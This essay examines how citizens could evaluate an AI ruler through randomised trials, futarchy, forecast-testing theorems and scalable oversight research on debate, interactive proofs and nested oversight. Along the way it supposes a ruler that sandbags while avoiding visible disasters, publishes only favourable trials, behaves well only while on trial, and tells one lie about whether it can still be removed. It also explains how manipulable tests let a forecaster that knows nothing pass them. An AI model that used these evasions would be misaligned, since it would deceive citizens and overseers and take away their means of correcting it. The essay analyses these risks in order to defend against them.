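An AI ruler could also run many more experiments than human governments do. Governments run few randomised trials, partly because trials take a lot of administration and ministers don't like to admit they aren't sure. A system that already ran the tax office and the schools could try hundreds of policies at once, track who received what, and stop the harmful ones early. On questions that a trial can settle, citizens might be better informed about their government than any electorate has been.

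Whether trials can answer this question depends on who designs them. Suppose the ruler tests 1,000 policies that do nothing. At the usual 5% significance level, about 25 will seem to help and about 25 will seem to do harm. If the ruler could choose which results to publish, it could show about 25 successes, each backed by a properly randomised trial. An independent office would therefore have to register every trial before it began, assign the policies at random, decide what to measure and when, and publish every result. It would also need its own people to collect the measurements, since the ruler might falsify statistics it gathered itself.

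The office should also be able to add policies to the list. A trial compares only the options it includes, so a ruler could hide a better tax reform by running flawless trials of mediocre ones. Opposition parties, universities and rival AI systems could propose alternatives. This would probably catch a lazy ruler, but it would do less against one with an idea that nobody else could think of.

Trials can mislead even when everyone is honest. If a tax cut in one region draws 1,000 jobs from a neighbouring region in the comparison group, the trial will show a gap of 2,000 jobs even though the country has gained none. Choosing regions that are far apart helps. Some policies, such as the exchange rate or a defence treaty, apply to the whole country and can't be tried in only some regions.

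A policy that works in one place may also fail in another. *Does this democracy work?* (Williams, 2025) takes an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Mexico's Progresa programme paid mothers in order to improve their children's welfare, and it succeeded largely because clinics could monitor the children's nutrition. Thirty countries copied it, whether or not they had comparable clinics, and many of the copies failed. An AI ruler might be better than people at spotting what a policy depends on, but citizens would need trials in the new place to find out whether it had spotted this correctly.

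The same office could randomise rulers instead of policies. It could give 20 regions to one AI system and 20 to another from a different developer, then compare everything that happened under each. This would come closest to showing directly how another ruler would have done. But a system that knew it was on trial would have a strong reason to behave well until the trial ended, so the regions would have to stay divided indefinitely, or the systems would have to be unsure when the trial would end.

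### Judging how the ruler decides

If results are hard to judge, citizens might look at how the ruler makes decisions. People judge courts this way. Most of us can't say whether a defendant was guilty, but we can say whether she had a lawyer and whether the jury heard the evidence. Spiekermann remarks in *The Evaluation of Democratic (and Other) Institutions* that theorists have done surprisingly little work on evaluating institutions, compared with how much they have written in defence of democracy.

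Williams thinks that procedures are often as hard to evaluate as outcomes. He compares this to a problem early chemists had. They needed an accurate thermometer to measure the temperature of water, but they could check the thermometer only if they already knew that temperature. Williams is criticizing epistemic democracy, the view that democracy is legitimate partly because it tends to make correct decisions, where "correct" usually means just. Its defenders have theorems showing that elections are reliable if voters are sincere, independent and competent enough. Williams accepts the theorems but objects that nobody can tell whether real voters meet these conditions without already knowing which decisions were correct.

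In Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the Leave campaign made misleading claims about the cost of membership. If many voters believed them, that is a reason to trust the result less, but it doesn't show whether the claims changed the result or whether voters would have chosen correctly without them. An audit of an AI ruler could have the same problem. Suppose auditors find that the ruler used faulty migration figures to plan new housing. This is a real defect, but they can't tell whether it mattered unless they can work out what the right plan was.

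Williams also considers starting from outcomes that everyone can agree about. The philosopher David Estlund proposes judging democracies by whether they avoid "primary bads" such as war, famine, economic collapse and genocide, and treating success in avoiding them as evidence that democracies do well on other matters. Williams replies that people disagree about which events belong on the list, and that any standard will seem too strict to some citizens and too lax to others. The second point is true but doesn't seem very damaging, because people can disagree about whether a particular war was justified and still agree that a famine is a failure.

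He is more convincing when he argues that avoiding disasters is poor evidence of general reliability. Voters and politicians may take care to prevent famine because there is so much to lose, but be careless about other matters. An AI ruler that was deliberately underperforming would have a similar reason to prevent every visible disaster, since disasters would get it removed, while giving citizens a fraction of what it could in everything else.

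Chemists got out of their circle by starting with the feeling of hot and cold, using it to build crude instruments, and then using the instruments to correct what they felt. They later found that the boiling point of water was less fixed than they had thought, so they used the temperature of steam instead. Williams prefers this approach for politics too, with experts using their views of decisions to revise their views of procedures, and vice versa. He leaves open whether it can work, because the public would have to trust the experts, and because research on a democracy can change how its citizens behave.

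Citizens could begin to judge an AI ruler in the same way. They would start with results they experience directly, such as whether the bus comes, use trials to check what the ruler tells them about these results, and gradually rely on it in areas where they have less evidence. Unlike a thermometer, though, a ruler could adjust what it reports to suit its own purposes. If it acted in bad faith, it could report accurately until people stopped checking.

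### Voting on aims and betting on policies

Williams discusses a study that treated economic growth as a measure of good decisions and found that American voters since 1980 had usually picked the presidential candidate who was better for growth. He objects that the candidate who is better for growth isn't always the right one. Under Robin Hanson's proposal, futarchy, citizens would vote on the measure of national welfare themselves. Betting markets would then predict which policies would raise it, and those policies would become law.

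Suppose the measure runs from 0 to 100 and officials will calculate it five years from now. In one market, people trade a contract that pays a dollar for every point if the tax reform passes. In another, the contract pays the same if the reform doesn't pass. If the prices are $64 and $61, traders expect the reform to add 3 points, so it passes. Everyone who traded in the second market gets their money back. Those in the first market wait five years, and anyone who sold at $64 makes money if the figure is 60.

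Futarchy provides an estimate of how both options would turn out before the decision is made, from people who lose money if they are wrong about the option that is chosen. Like an election, it can't reveal how the other option would have turned out, since bets on that option never pay out. Futarchy also removes much of the need to judge a ruler afterward, because citizens would only have to know what they wanted. An AI system that understood taxation better than anyone else could earn money by correcting the market price, without holding office.

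The prices can mislead if a better-informed ruler keeps the final say. Suppose the reform does nothing, but the ruler can foresee booms and passes the reform only when one is coming. Welfare is 70 in booms and 50 in slumps. Traders who have noticed the ruler's habit will correctly price the two contracts at $70 and $50, and a useless reform will look as if it adds 20 points. Hanson's version largely avoids this because the prices determine the decision. Another fix is to decide one proposal in twenty by lottery and pay out only on those, which makes the prices forecasts of a randomised trial. Traders would then get their money back nineteen times out of twenty, giving them less reason to research carefully.

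Markets would also work poorly in the cases where citizens most need help. Few people will tie up their savings for forty years to profit from a forecast about pensions, and nobody could collect on a bet that civilisation will collapse. If a catastrophe would reduce welfare from 60 to 0, a policy that raises the yearly risk from 0.1% to 1% lowers expected welfare by only about half a point in the first year, a change easily lost among everything else that moves the price. Market prices would show which policies traders expected to raise the measure citizens had voted for, but citizens would still need some way to tell whether that measure was a good one.

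Futarchy might still restrain an AI ruler in more ordinary matters, particularly if rival systems could propose policies and bet against the ruler's. But if one system dominated the trading, the price would mostly reflect that system's opinion, and citizens would again have to decide whether to believe it.

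## Can correct forecasts prove a ruler's competence?

Citizens might decide whether to believe an AI ruler by checking how its earlier predictions turned out. The ruler would publish thousands of forecasts a year, about harvests, unemployment and hospital admissions, and a statistics office would compare them with what happened. Nobody would need to understand how the ruler made the forecasts, just as Goldman's laypeople can see that an eclipse came on the predicted day without knowing any astronomy.

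Eclipse forecasts are easy to check because they are definite. A ruler would mostly forecast probabilities, and one event can't refute a probability. If the ruler puts the chance of a recession at 25% and a recession comes, the forecast may still have been right. Citizens would have to judge many forecasts together, and mathematicians have found strict limits on what people can learn that way.

### Calibration

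The usual standard for judging forecasts is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Many human experts are poorly calibrated. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that optimistic pundits gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true only 15% of the time, while pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time.

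However, passing by itself doesn't prove much. This table, adapted from one of Foster and Vohra's, shows six days of weather and the chances of rain that three forecasters gave.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain | |
| Ana | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | yes |
| Ben | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | yes |
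| Cleo | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | no |

Ana is calibrated because it rained on half the days for which she said 50%, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Ben is also calibrated, and he got every day right. Cleo isn't calibrated, because it never rained when she said 10% and always rained when she said 90%, but her forecasts are nearly as useful as Ben's.

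Ana at least had to know that it rains half the time, but a forecaster can pass a weak enough test without knowing even that. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a test that compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. To pass it, a forecaster says 50% on the first day. After that, she says 100% whenever her forecasts so far have been too low on average, and 0% whenever they have been too high. This amounts to predicting that each day will be like the day before. After 100 days, her average forecast is off by exactly half a percentage point, whatever the weather.

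That trick fails the full calibration test, which groups days by the number she gave and checks each group separately. In the table's weather, she would say 100% before every dry day except the first. Any fixed rule fails in some weather, for instance if it rains whenever the rule gives a chance of rain below 50% and stays dry otherwise. But if she chooses her numbers partly at random, the weather can't depend on them in this way. Foster and Vohra proved that a suitable random method is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather, even if the forecaster knows nothing about it. They wrote up the result in 1991 but published it only in 1998, after several journals had rejected it on the grounds that it "cannot be true", according to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022).

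### How someone who knows nothing can pass

Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker", who chooses the weather and wants the forecaster to look bad. It depends on the difference between two claims:

- For every strategy of the rainmaker, there is a forecasting method that is calibrated against it.
- There is a forecasting method that is calibrated against every strategy of the rainmaker.

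Every strategy has a calibrated reply, because a forecaster who knows the strategy can work out each day's chance of rain and announce it. It doesn't normally follow that a single method works against all strategies, just as, in Hart's example, the fact that every child has a mother doesn't mean that all children have the same mother.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers games in which two players with opposed interests have finitely many options and may randomise. In such a game, a player who commits to a randomised plan in advance can do as well as one who learns the opponent's plan before replying. Hart turns forecasting into a game of this kind by rounding the forecasts and fixing the number of days. Since a forecaster who knew the rainmaker's plan could be calibrated, one who doesn't know it can also be calibrated by randomising.

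Hart shows that the method needs at most *N*³ days of daily forecasts to bring the expected gap between forecasts and observed frequencies down to 1/*N*. Reducing the gap to 10 percentage points takes at most 1,000 days, and reducing it to 5 points takes at most 8,000 days, or about 22 years.

To state Foster and Vohra's theorem precisely, write *w*(*p*) for the share of days on which the forecast was *p*, and *r*(*p*) for the frequency of rain on those days. The calibration score is the sum, over all the forecasts used, of

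*w*(*p*) × (*r*(*p*) − *p*)²

and a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero. The theorem is that there is a randomised method which, on every possible sequence of weather, brings the score as close to zero as anyone likes, with a probability as close to 1 as anyone likes, given enough days.

Making the calibration test stricter doesn't screen out ignorant forecasters. A statistician could check calibration separately on even days, on days after rain, or on days picked out by any other rule a computer can apply. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass all of these checks at once.

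### Every fair test of a lone forecaster

A manipulable test is one that someone with no knowledge of the subject can pass by choosing forecasts strategically. Calibration might just be an unlucky choice of test, but Alvaro Sandroni showed in another paper of 2003 that the problem is general. His result covers any test that reaches a verdict after a set number of periods and is likely to pass a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. As Foster and Vohra state it:

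- Suppose that, whatever process generates the events, a forecaster who announces its true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Then there is a randomised method that passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of events.

If a test with a deadline passes real experts 95% of the time, a person who knows nothing can also pass it 95% of the time. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that even without a deadline, however much data the tester collects, the ignorant forecaster can get as close as she likes to the experts' pass rate, provided that the test uses only the events that occurred and the forecasts made along the way.

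Statisticians call the rejection of a correct hypothesis a type I error. Here, a test is free of type I errors if it is unlikely to reject a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever they are. The proof depends on this property. It means that a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would be likely to pass by reporting them, whatever those probabilities were. The minimax theorem then implies that there is a method for passing without knowing them. If the test is likely to reject some correct forecasts, there may be true probabilities for which no forecast is likely to pass, and the argument fails.

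*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) describes a test that an ignorant forecaster can almost always pass. A forecaster passes if she gave the actual sequence of events a higher probability than a benchmark did. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no events and the benchmark treats each as a coin toss, so that all 1,024 possible sequences are equally likely. An ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and spreads its probability evenly over the other 1,023. She gives each of those sequences a slightly higher probability than the benchmark does, so she passes with a probability of 99.9%.

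One way to strengthen the test is to require the ruler to beat, by a wide margin such as 100 to 1, a benchmark that always forecasts 50%. If the events really are coin tosses, no forecasting method then gives her more than a 1% chance of passing. But an expert who correctly forecasts 50% every time will also fail. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, study a test of this kind. It rejects anyone whose forecasts stay too close to 50%, whatever the outcomes, but an ignorant forecaster can no longer be sure of passing.

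More generally, Pomatto works out when a tester can exclude ignorant forecasters by ruling out some theories in advance. This works if someone who is unsure which of the permitted theories is true, and averages over them, produces forecasts that match none of them. For example, if a machine is known to succeed either 90% or 10% of the time, a forecast of 50% shows that the forecaster doesn't know which. Citizens could safely narrow the possibilities this far on few economic questions, and a ruler that understood the economy better than they did might hold a correct theory that they had ruled out.

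There are other escapes, but a very capable ruler weakens most of them:

- The tester can demand a complete theory at the start, including what the forecaster would predict after events that never happen. Some tests of this kind aren't manipulable. But an ignorant forecaster can still put off failure for any number of periods she chooses in advance, as Olszewski and Sandroni show.
- The tester can keep the test secret. An ignorant forecaster needs to know the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will pick each one. A ruler good at predicting people might guess them.
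- The tester can rely on the forecaster's limited computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which is thought to be infeasible. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test, and an AI ruler judged by citizens would fit that description rather well.

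### Comparing two forecasters

Testers do much better with two forecasters if one of them is informed. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose cross-calibration, which compares forecasts with how often the event happens, separately for each combination of the experts' forecasts. Suppose one expert often puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% in months when another puts it at 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so at least one expert will fail the test. An informed expert is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. An ignorant expert tested alongside an informed one fails unless the truth belongs to a set of possibilities that is small in a technical sense.

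*Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) showed that a simple test can identify the informed expert within a fixed time. The test multiplies together the probabilities each expert gave to what happened, and favours the expert with the larger product.

For example, one forecaster says that each of a series of independent events has an 80% chance, another says 50%, and the truth is 80%. A citizen starts out thinking that either is equally likely to be right. Each time the event happens, the odds in favour of the first forecaster are multiplied by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. Each time it doesn't, they are multiplied by 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises on average by

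0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193

per event. Odds of 100 to 1 have a logarithm of about 4.605, so she needs about 4.605 ÷ 0.193 ≈ 24 events. Luck still matters at that point. If 20 of the 24 events happen, the odds are about 310 to 1, but if only 17 do, they are less than 5 to 1.

| True chance, given by the informed forecaster | Chance given by the rival | Events needed on average for odds of 100 to 1 |
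|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 24 |
| 80% | 70% | 179 |
| 80% | 75% | 658 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 683 |

An AI ruler that knew much more than people could prove it fairly quickly by outscoring the best human forecasters. The impossibility theorems don't rule this out, because citizens would be testing only whether the ruler knows more than its rivals. An independent office would have to choose the questions, since the ruler could otherwise pick the ones on which humans are weakest.

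The comparison is much worse at revealing how much the ruler knows. Suppose the ruler knows the chance is 80% but publishes 70%. It still reaches odds of 100 to 1 over a human panel that forecasts 50%, after about 28 events instead of 24. Nobody has reason to suspect that it held something back. A rival system that forecast 80% would reveal this, but only after about 179 events. Forecasts of rare disasters remain nearly untestable, because each of the 683 events in the last row of the table could take a year.

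Comparison also needs at least one informed forecaster. In *Manipulability of comparative tests* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none of the experts knows anything, they can all, without coordinating, produce false forecasts that are likely to pass whatever happens. Their result again assumes that the test seldom rejects true forecasts. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version of cross-calibration that two ignorant experts can hardly ever both pass, but some real experts fail it too.

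They also have to assume that the experts choose their random numbers independently, because ignorant experts who could coordinate their choices would act as a single expert and pass. This assumption is hard to meet for AI systems, particularly if they are copies of one model.

### Testing against citizens' own beliefs

A tester who has some opinion about the subject can act as the second forecaster herself. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, Stewart (2009) gives her a prior, meaning a probability for each process that might be generating the events. She updates it as events come in and uses it to make her own forecasts. The expert passes if his forecasts end up fitting the events better than hers and remain sufficiently different from hers. Without the requirement to differ, he could gamble until he was ahead and then keep his lead by copying her forecasts.

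According to the tester's beliefs, an ignorant expert has no chance of passing this test in the long run. The test wrongly rejects a few informed experts (type I errors), but only when the tester's own forecasts approach the truth quickly without their help, so these errors do little damage.

Citizens could test the ruler against the pooled forecasts of human economists. However, the test's guarantee against ignorant rulers holds only relative to the economists' prior. If the economists gave no weight to the way the economy actually worked, an ignorant ruler might beat them by luck. The economists would be in roughly that position if a ruler's policies worked through mechanisms that nobody had thought of.

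### Paying for results instead of testing knowledge

Citizens may not care whether the ruler knows the true probabilities if they do well by acting on its forecasts. Calibration is of some use here. Suppose that a city closes its floodgates whenever the forecast chance of a flood is above 30%. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that if forecasts are calibrated separately for the occasions that lead to each action, treating them as true is the policy with the best worst-case result. The city then gets, on average, the benefit that the forecasts led it to expect. That benefit may be small, since a forecaster like Ana can also pass this test of calibration.

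*The Principal-Agent Approach to Testing Experts* (Olszewski and Pęski, 2011) shows that a contract can often let a decision maker do as well as if she knew whether her expert was informed, without her ever finding out. The expert chooses a grace period during which she can't dismiss him. After that, she dismisses him for good as soon as her average payoff falls below what she would have earned from her default actions. Until then, she covers his costs and pays him a small bonus proportional to her payoff. An informed expert makes her nearly as well off as possible, and an ignorant one leaves her almost no worse off than her default actions would.

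This works fully only for someone who doesn't mind waiting. Losses during a fifty-year grace period don't change an average taken over infinite time, although people still have to bear them. If the parties care even slightly less about later payoffs than earlier ones, the ideal contract no longer exists. Very patient parties can come close to it, provided the decision maker can rehire an expert after a period without him.

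The scheme also assumes she can tell what her default action would have earned. Someone who carried an umbrella on a dry day knows she could have left it at home, because the umbrella didn't affect the weather. Citizens who followed the ruler's advice on taxes never see how the old taxes would have worked, so they can't tell when the contract requires them to dismiss the ruler.

### From forecasting to ruling

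In Hart's game the forecaster and the rainmaker are different players, but a ruler would be both. It could forecast that employment will rise by 2% and then adjust its policies until that happened. If it could have achieved 6%, it would have a perfect forecasting record while delivering only a third of the possible gain. The record would still be evidence that the ruler was competent at controlling outcomes, since human governments can't hit their targets nearly so well. But citizens might easily take it for evidence that 2% was the most anyone could expect.

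Forecasts can also come true because people believe them. If a trusted ruler announces that a bank has a 90% chance of failing, depositors will withdraw their money and the bank will probably fail. An office could prevent this by keeping the forecasts sealed until the outcomes are known. The ruler could still steer events towards its forecasts, so the office would also need to ask about events the ruler can't influence, such as the weather or elections abroad. The more powerful the ruler, the fewer such events there are, and skill at forecasting foreign elections is weak evidence of skill at running schools.

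Randomised trials would help more. The ruler could forecast how each of forty regions would do with and without a reform, before the office drew lots to decide which regions got it. The ruler would then have to predict the effects of its policy without choosing where to apply it. It could still cheat by neglecting the regions without the reform, if it governed them too.

Correct forecasts do not show that a ruler is acting in good faith. A ruler could correctly forecast every effect of its tax reform, including how much pensioners would lose, and still have chosen the reform to benefit the company that built it. Lying about the effects would make it a little easier to catch, because a series of forecasts that all erred in its favour would look suspicious.

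A ruler could still tell the truth about nearly everything and lie once. Foster and Vohra mention fund managers who look good for long periods by taking risks that rarely materialize. Similarly, a ruler might make 10,000 honest forecasts and one false one, about whether citizens could still remove the ruler after a new law passed. The lie would hardly change the ruler's score, and by the time citizens discovered it, they might no longer be able to act on it.

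## Can weaker judges check a stronger AI with help?

An AI ruler with a good forecasting record could still be wrong in its next important claim, so citizens may want to check such claims one at a time. They couldn't have worked out most of the answers themselves, but checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a person can check a completed sudoku in a minute even if it took an hour to solve.

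Scalable oversight is the field of AI research that develops methods for people, often helped by AI, to supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task. None of the experiments described here involved a real government, but they are the closest thing we have to a test of whether citizens could judge an AI ruler.

### Checking what you couldn't have worked out

A woman tells her colour-blind friend that one of two balls is red and the other green. They look identical to him. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she will always know. Otherwise she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. If she is right all ten times, he has good reason to believe her, although he still can't see the difference.

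In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions that the prover can't predict. Checking an answer this way can take much less work than computing it. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. A verifier can test a claimed answer with a random column of zeros and ones, which takes about three million multiplications, and a wrong answer will fail at least half the time. Ten such tests take 3% of the work and give a wrong answer at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, however clever or dishonest the prover is.

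*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends the idea to a person questioning a language model. In its main example, a model draws up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. She then picks requirements at random and checks them against the original records. She rejects the schedule at the first failure and accepts it after enough passes.

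Unlike a computer, she sometimes makes mistakes. Write *q* for the highest chance that a false claim passes a check she carries out correctly, and *c* for the lowest chance that she carries it out correctly. If every mistake lets the false claim through, its chance of passing one check is at most

1 − *c* × (1 − *q*)

With 100 requirements and one conflict, *q* is 0.99. If she is 90% reliable, a bad schedule passes each check up to 99.1% of the time, and she needs 332 passes in a row to cut the risk of accepting it to 5%. She would do better to go through the whole list twice, which takes 200 checks and would catch the conflict 99% of the time if her mistakes were independent.

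Each additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail because the judge makes a mistake or the model answers poorly. Zhang and colleagues therefore find that a review can be too long as well as too short. They haven't tested the method on people, and they assumed the human error rates in their examples.

The method also has demanding conditions. The claim must be definitely true or false and must stay the same throughout the review. If it is false, each check that counts as evidence must have a known chance of exposing it, however the model answers. The person must be able to carry out the checks reliably even if the model words its answers to confuse her.

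Some of a ruler's claims would meet these conditions. If the ruler says it created 200,000 jobs and publishes a list of them, inspectors can visit the employers of a random sample. If a tenth of the jobs don't exist, 29 visits have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. But the claim that a tax reform created those jobs could be false even if every job on the list is real, and no list of simple facts would settle it.

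### Two AIs argue about the tax reform

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate that might help with claims like this. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides who is right. Each is trained or instructed to win, and exposing the other's mistakes helps it do so.

Suppose a citizen who knows no economics has to judge whether the ruler's reform raised employment. The first system says it did, because employment rose by 2% after the reform and by only 0.5% in neighbouring countries. The second replies that the country had an export boom that its neighbours missed, and that 120,000 of the 200,000 new jobs are at exporting firms. The first says that those firms started hiring only after the wage tax fell. The second says that the largest of them had signed their foreign contracts and announced the new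 jobs five months before anyone proposed the reform, and the judge can look up the announcements.

The debaters reduced a hard question to a date in a newspaper, so she didn't have to think of exports herself or know how to compare economies. If the second system is right about the date, she has good reason to doubt the first system's figure. She still can't conclude that the reform created no jobs, since 80,000 of them were at other firms, but the debate can move on to those.

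Debate can in principle help a judge check very long arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. A debater who knows where the mistake is can say which half contains it, then which quarter, and so on. After ten rounds the judge has only one step to check.

The usual alternative in experiments is consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer and the judge questions it. A consultant arguing for the reform would mention the neighbouring countries, but the judge would have to think to ask about exports. A ruler that explained its own record to parliament would be a consultant in this sense, even if members could ask as many questions as they liked.

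Debate helps the judge more than consultancy does only if lies are harder to defend than to expose. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described an important exception they called obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate.

For example, the first system might support its answer with an economic model of 1,000 equations, one of which contains a subtle error that reverses the result. The second system knows the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because it conflicts with a randomised trial, but can't find the error. If it challenges an equation at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the faulty one. It can tell the judge there must be a mistake, but a dishonest debater would say the same about a sound model. The first system may not know where the error is either. It could build many complicated models and present one that happened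 to give the answer it wanted.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in which the second debater only has to estimate how likely each step is to be correct. They proved that an honest debater can then win without finding the flaw, but only for arguments whose conclusions don't change when those estimates change slightly. A long economic model could easily fail to meet that condition.

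### What happened when people judged the debates

In the first experiments, run in 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text they couldn't read in full. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with human debaters who had read a story and argued over two possible answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

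Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2024 with language models as debaters. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% without help to 88%, and that of weaker language models from 48% to 76%. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but stronger consultants made them less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether they were arguing for the right or the wrong answer. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but when the debaters couldn't quote from a text hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

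These experiments create a capability gap by hiding a story from the judges, and that gap is unusually easy to bridge. The judges could have understood the story by reading it, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. But citizens could have access to every document an AI ruler used and still not understand its decision.

A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), came closer to that situation. Its 507 participants answered questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose between two statements, saw an AI debate or one of the alternatives, and chose again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate in turns of at most 100 words.

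| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, groups voting with more weight for confident members | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains from debate were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a promising way for people to supervise AI and that consultancy isn't. The first conclusion seems fair, but the contrast with consultancy is weaker than it looks. People in the debate condition started ten points lower than those in the consultancy condition, so they had more room to improve. They finished nine points higher, but judging from the percentages, each group had only about 80 to 90 people, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

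The voting result offers some support for Aristotle's view that a crowd can judge better than its members. But discussing a debate in groups did not improve people's individual answers, of which 63.0% were correct before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Even with the best method, groups were wrong about a third of the time on questions that took a few minutes to argue.

Citizens might also use weaker AI systems that they trust as judges, since these don't get tired and can read thousands of debates a day. The larger ones in this study were right more often than people, probably because they already knew many of the facts, but debate didn't help them as reliably as it helped people. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could have been due to chance. Panels of identical models were no more accurate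 with seven members than with three. When their members discussed a case, those in the minority tended to give in to the majority, more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion did improve the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%, so citizens who used AI judges would probably want a mixture of models.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines whether debate helps a weaker AI judge give accurate rewards to a stronger system during training. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An AI ruler would easily meet that condition, but so would a critic far less capable than the ruler.

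### When deferring is the better policy

Most of these experiments make the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. A competent ruler would be right far more often, and citizens would know this. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues therefore told participants that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not more accurate overall. In the second study, people searched the internet to check the AI's answers and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

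Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study in which people working with an AI had outscored both people alone and the AI alone. Some of the advantage may have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest. This strategy isn't oversight, and it stops working once the AI knows everything the people know.

The more reliable a ruler is, the more good decisions its judges will reject for each bad one they stop. Suppose it gets 990 decisions out of 1,000 right, and a citizens' panel catches half of its mistakes but wrongly rejects 2% of its good decisions. The panel will stop 5 bad decisions and about 20 good ones. This is worthwhile only if a bad decision does more than about four times as much harm as a good one does good. The panel should therefore spend its time on decisions that could do great or lasting damage and leave routine ones,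 such as bus timetables, to the ruler.

On harder questions, a judge's approval can also stop being evidence that an answer is correct. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers. Haiku chose its own questions and didn't follow the researchers' checking procedure. On a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the correct first answers and 15% of the wrong ones without any change. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones. A different pair of models did better on the harder exam, accepting 73% of correct answers, but it also accepted 37% of wrong ones.

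### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes with the size of the gap. They had language models of different abilities play four games, with one side overseeing and the other trying to get past it. They rated the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected chance of winning of

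1 ÷ (1 + 10^(400 ÷ 400)) = 1 ÷ 11

or about 9%. They took each model's general ability from a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A gap of 400 there means that people should prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven.

They then estimated how well nested oversight would work, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. If each of four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the chain succeeds only 41% of the time. These are their estimates for a total gap of 400, using the best number of steps for each game:

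| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw hidden in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other three games, a player acting at random would almost never win. The estimates also come from lines fitted to the results of single games, and no one has run the whole chain. Engels and colleagues expect success to fall further as the gap grows.

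Debate did somewhat better on one set of questions, where stronger debaters were no better at beating a given judge, while stronger judges were right more often. If this held generally, citizens could improve their judging without keeping up with the ruler. But on another set of questions, stronger judges did hardly any better.

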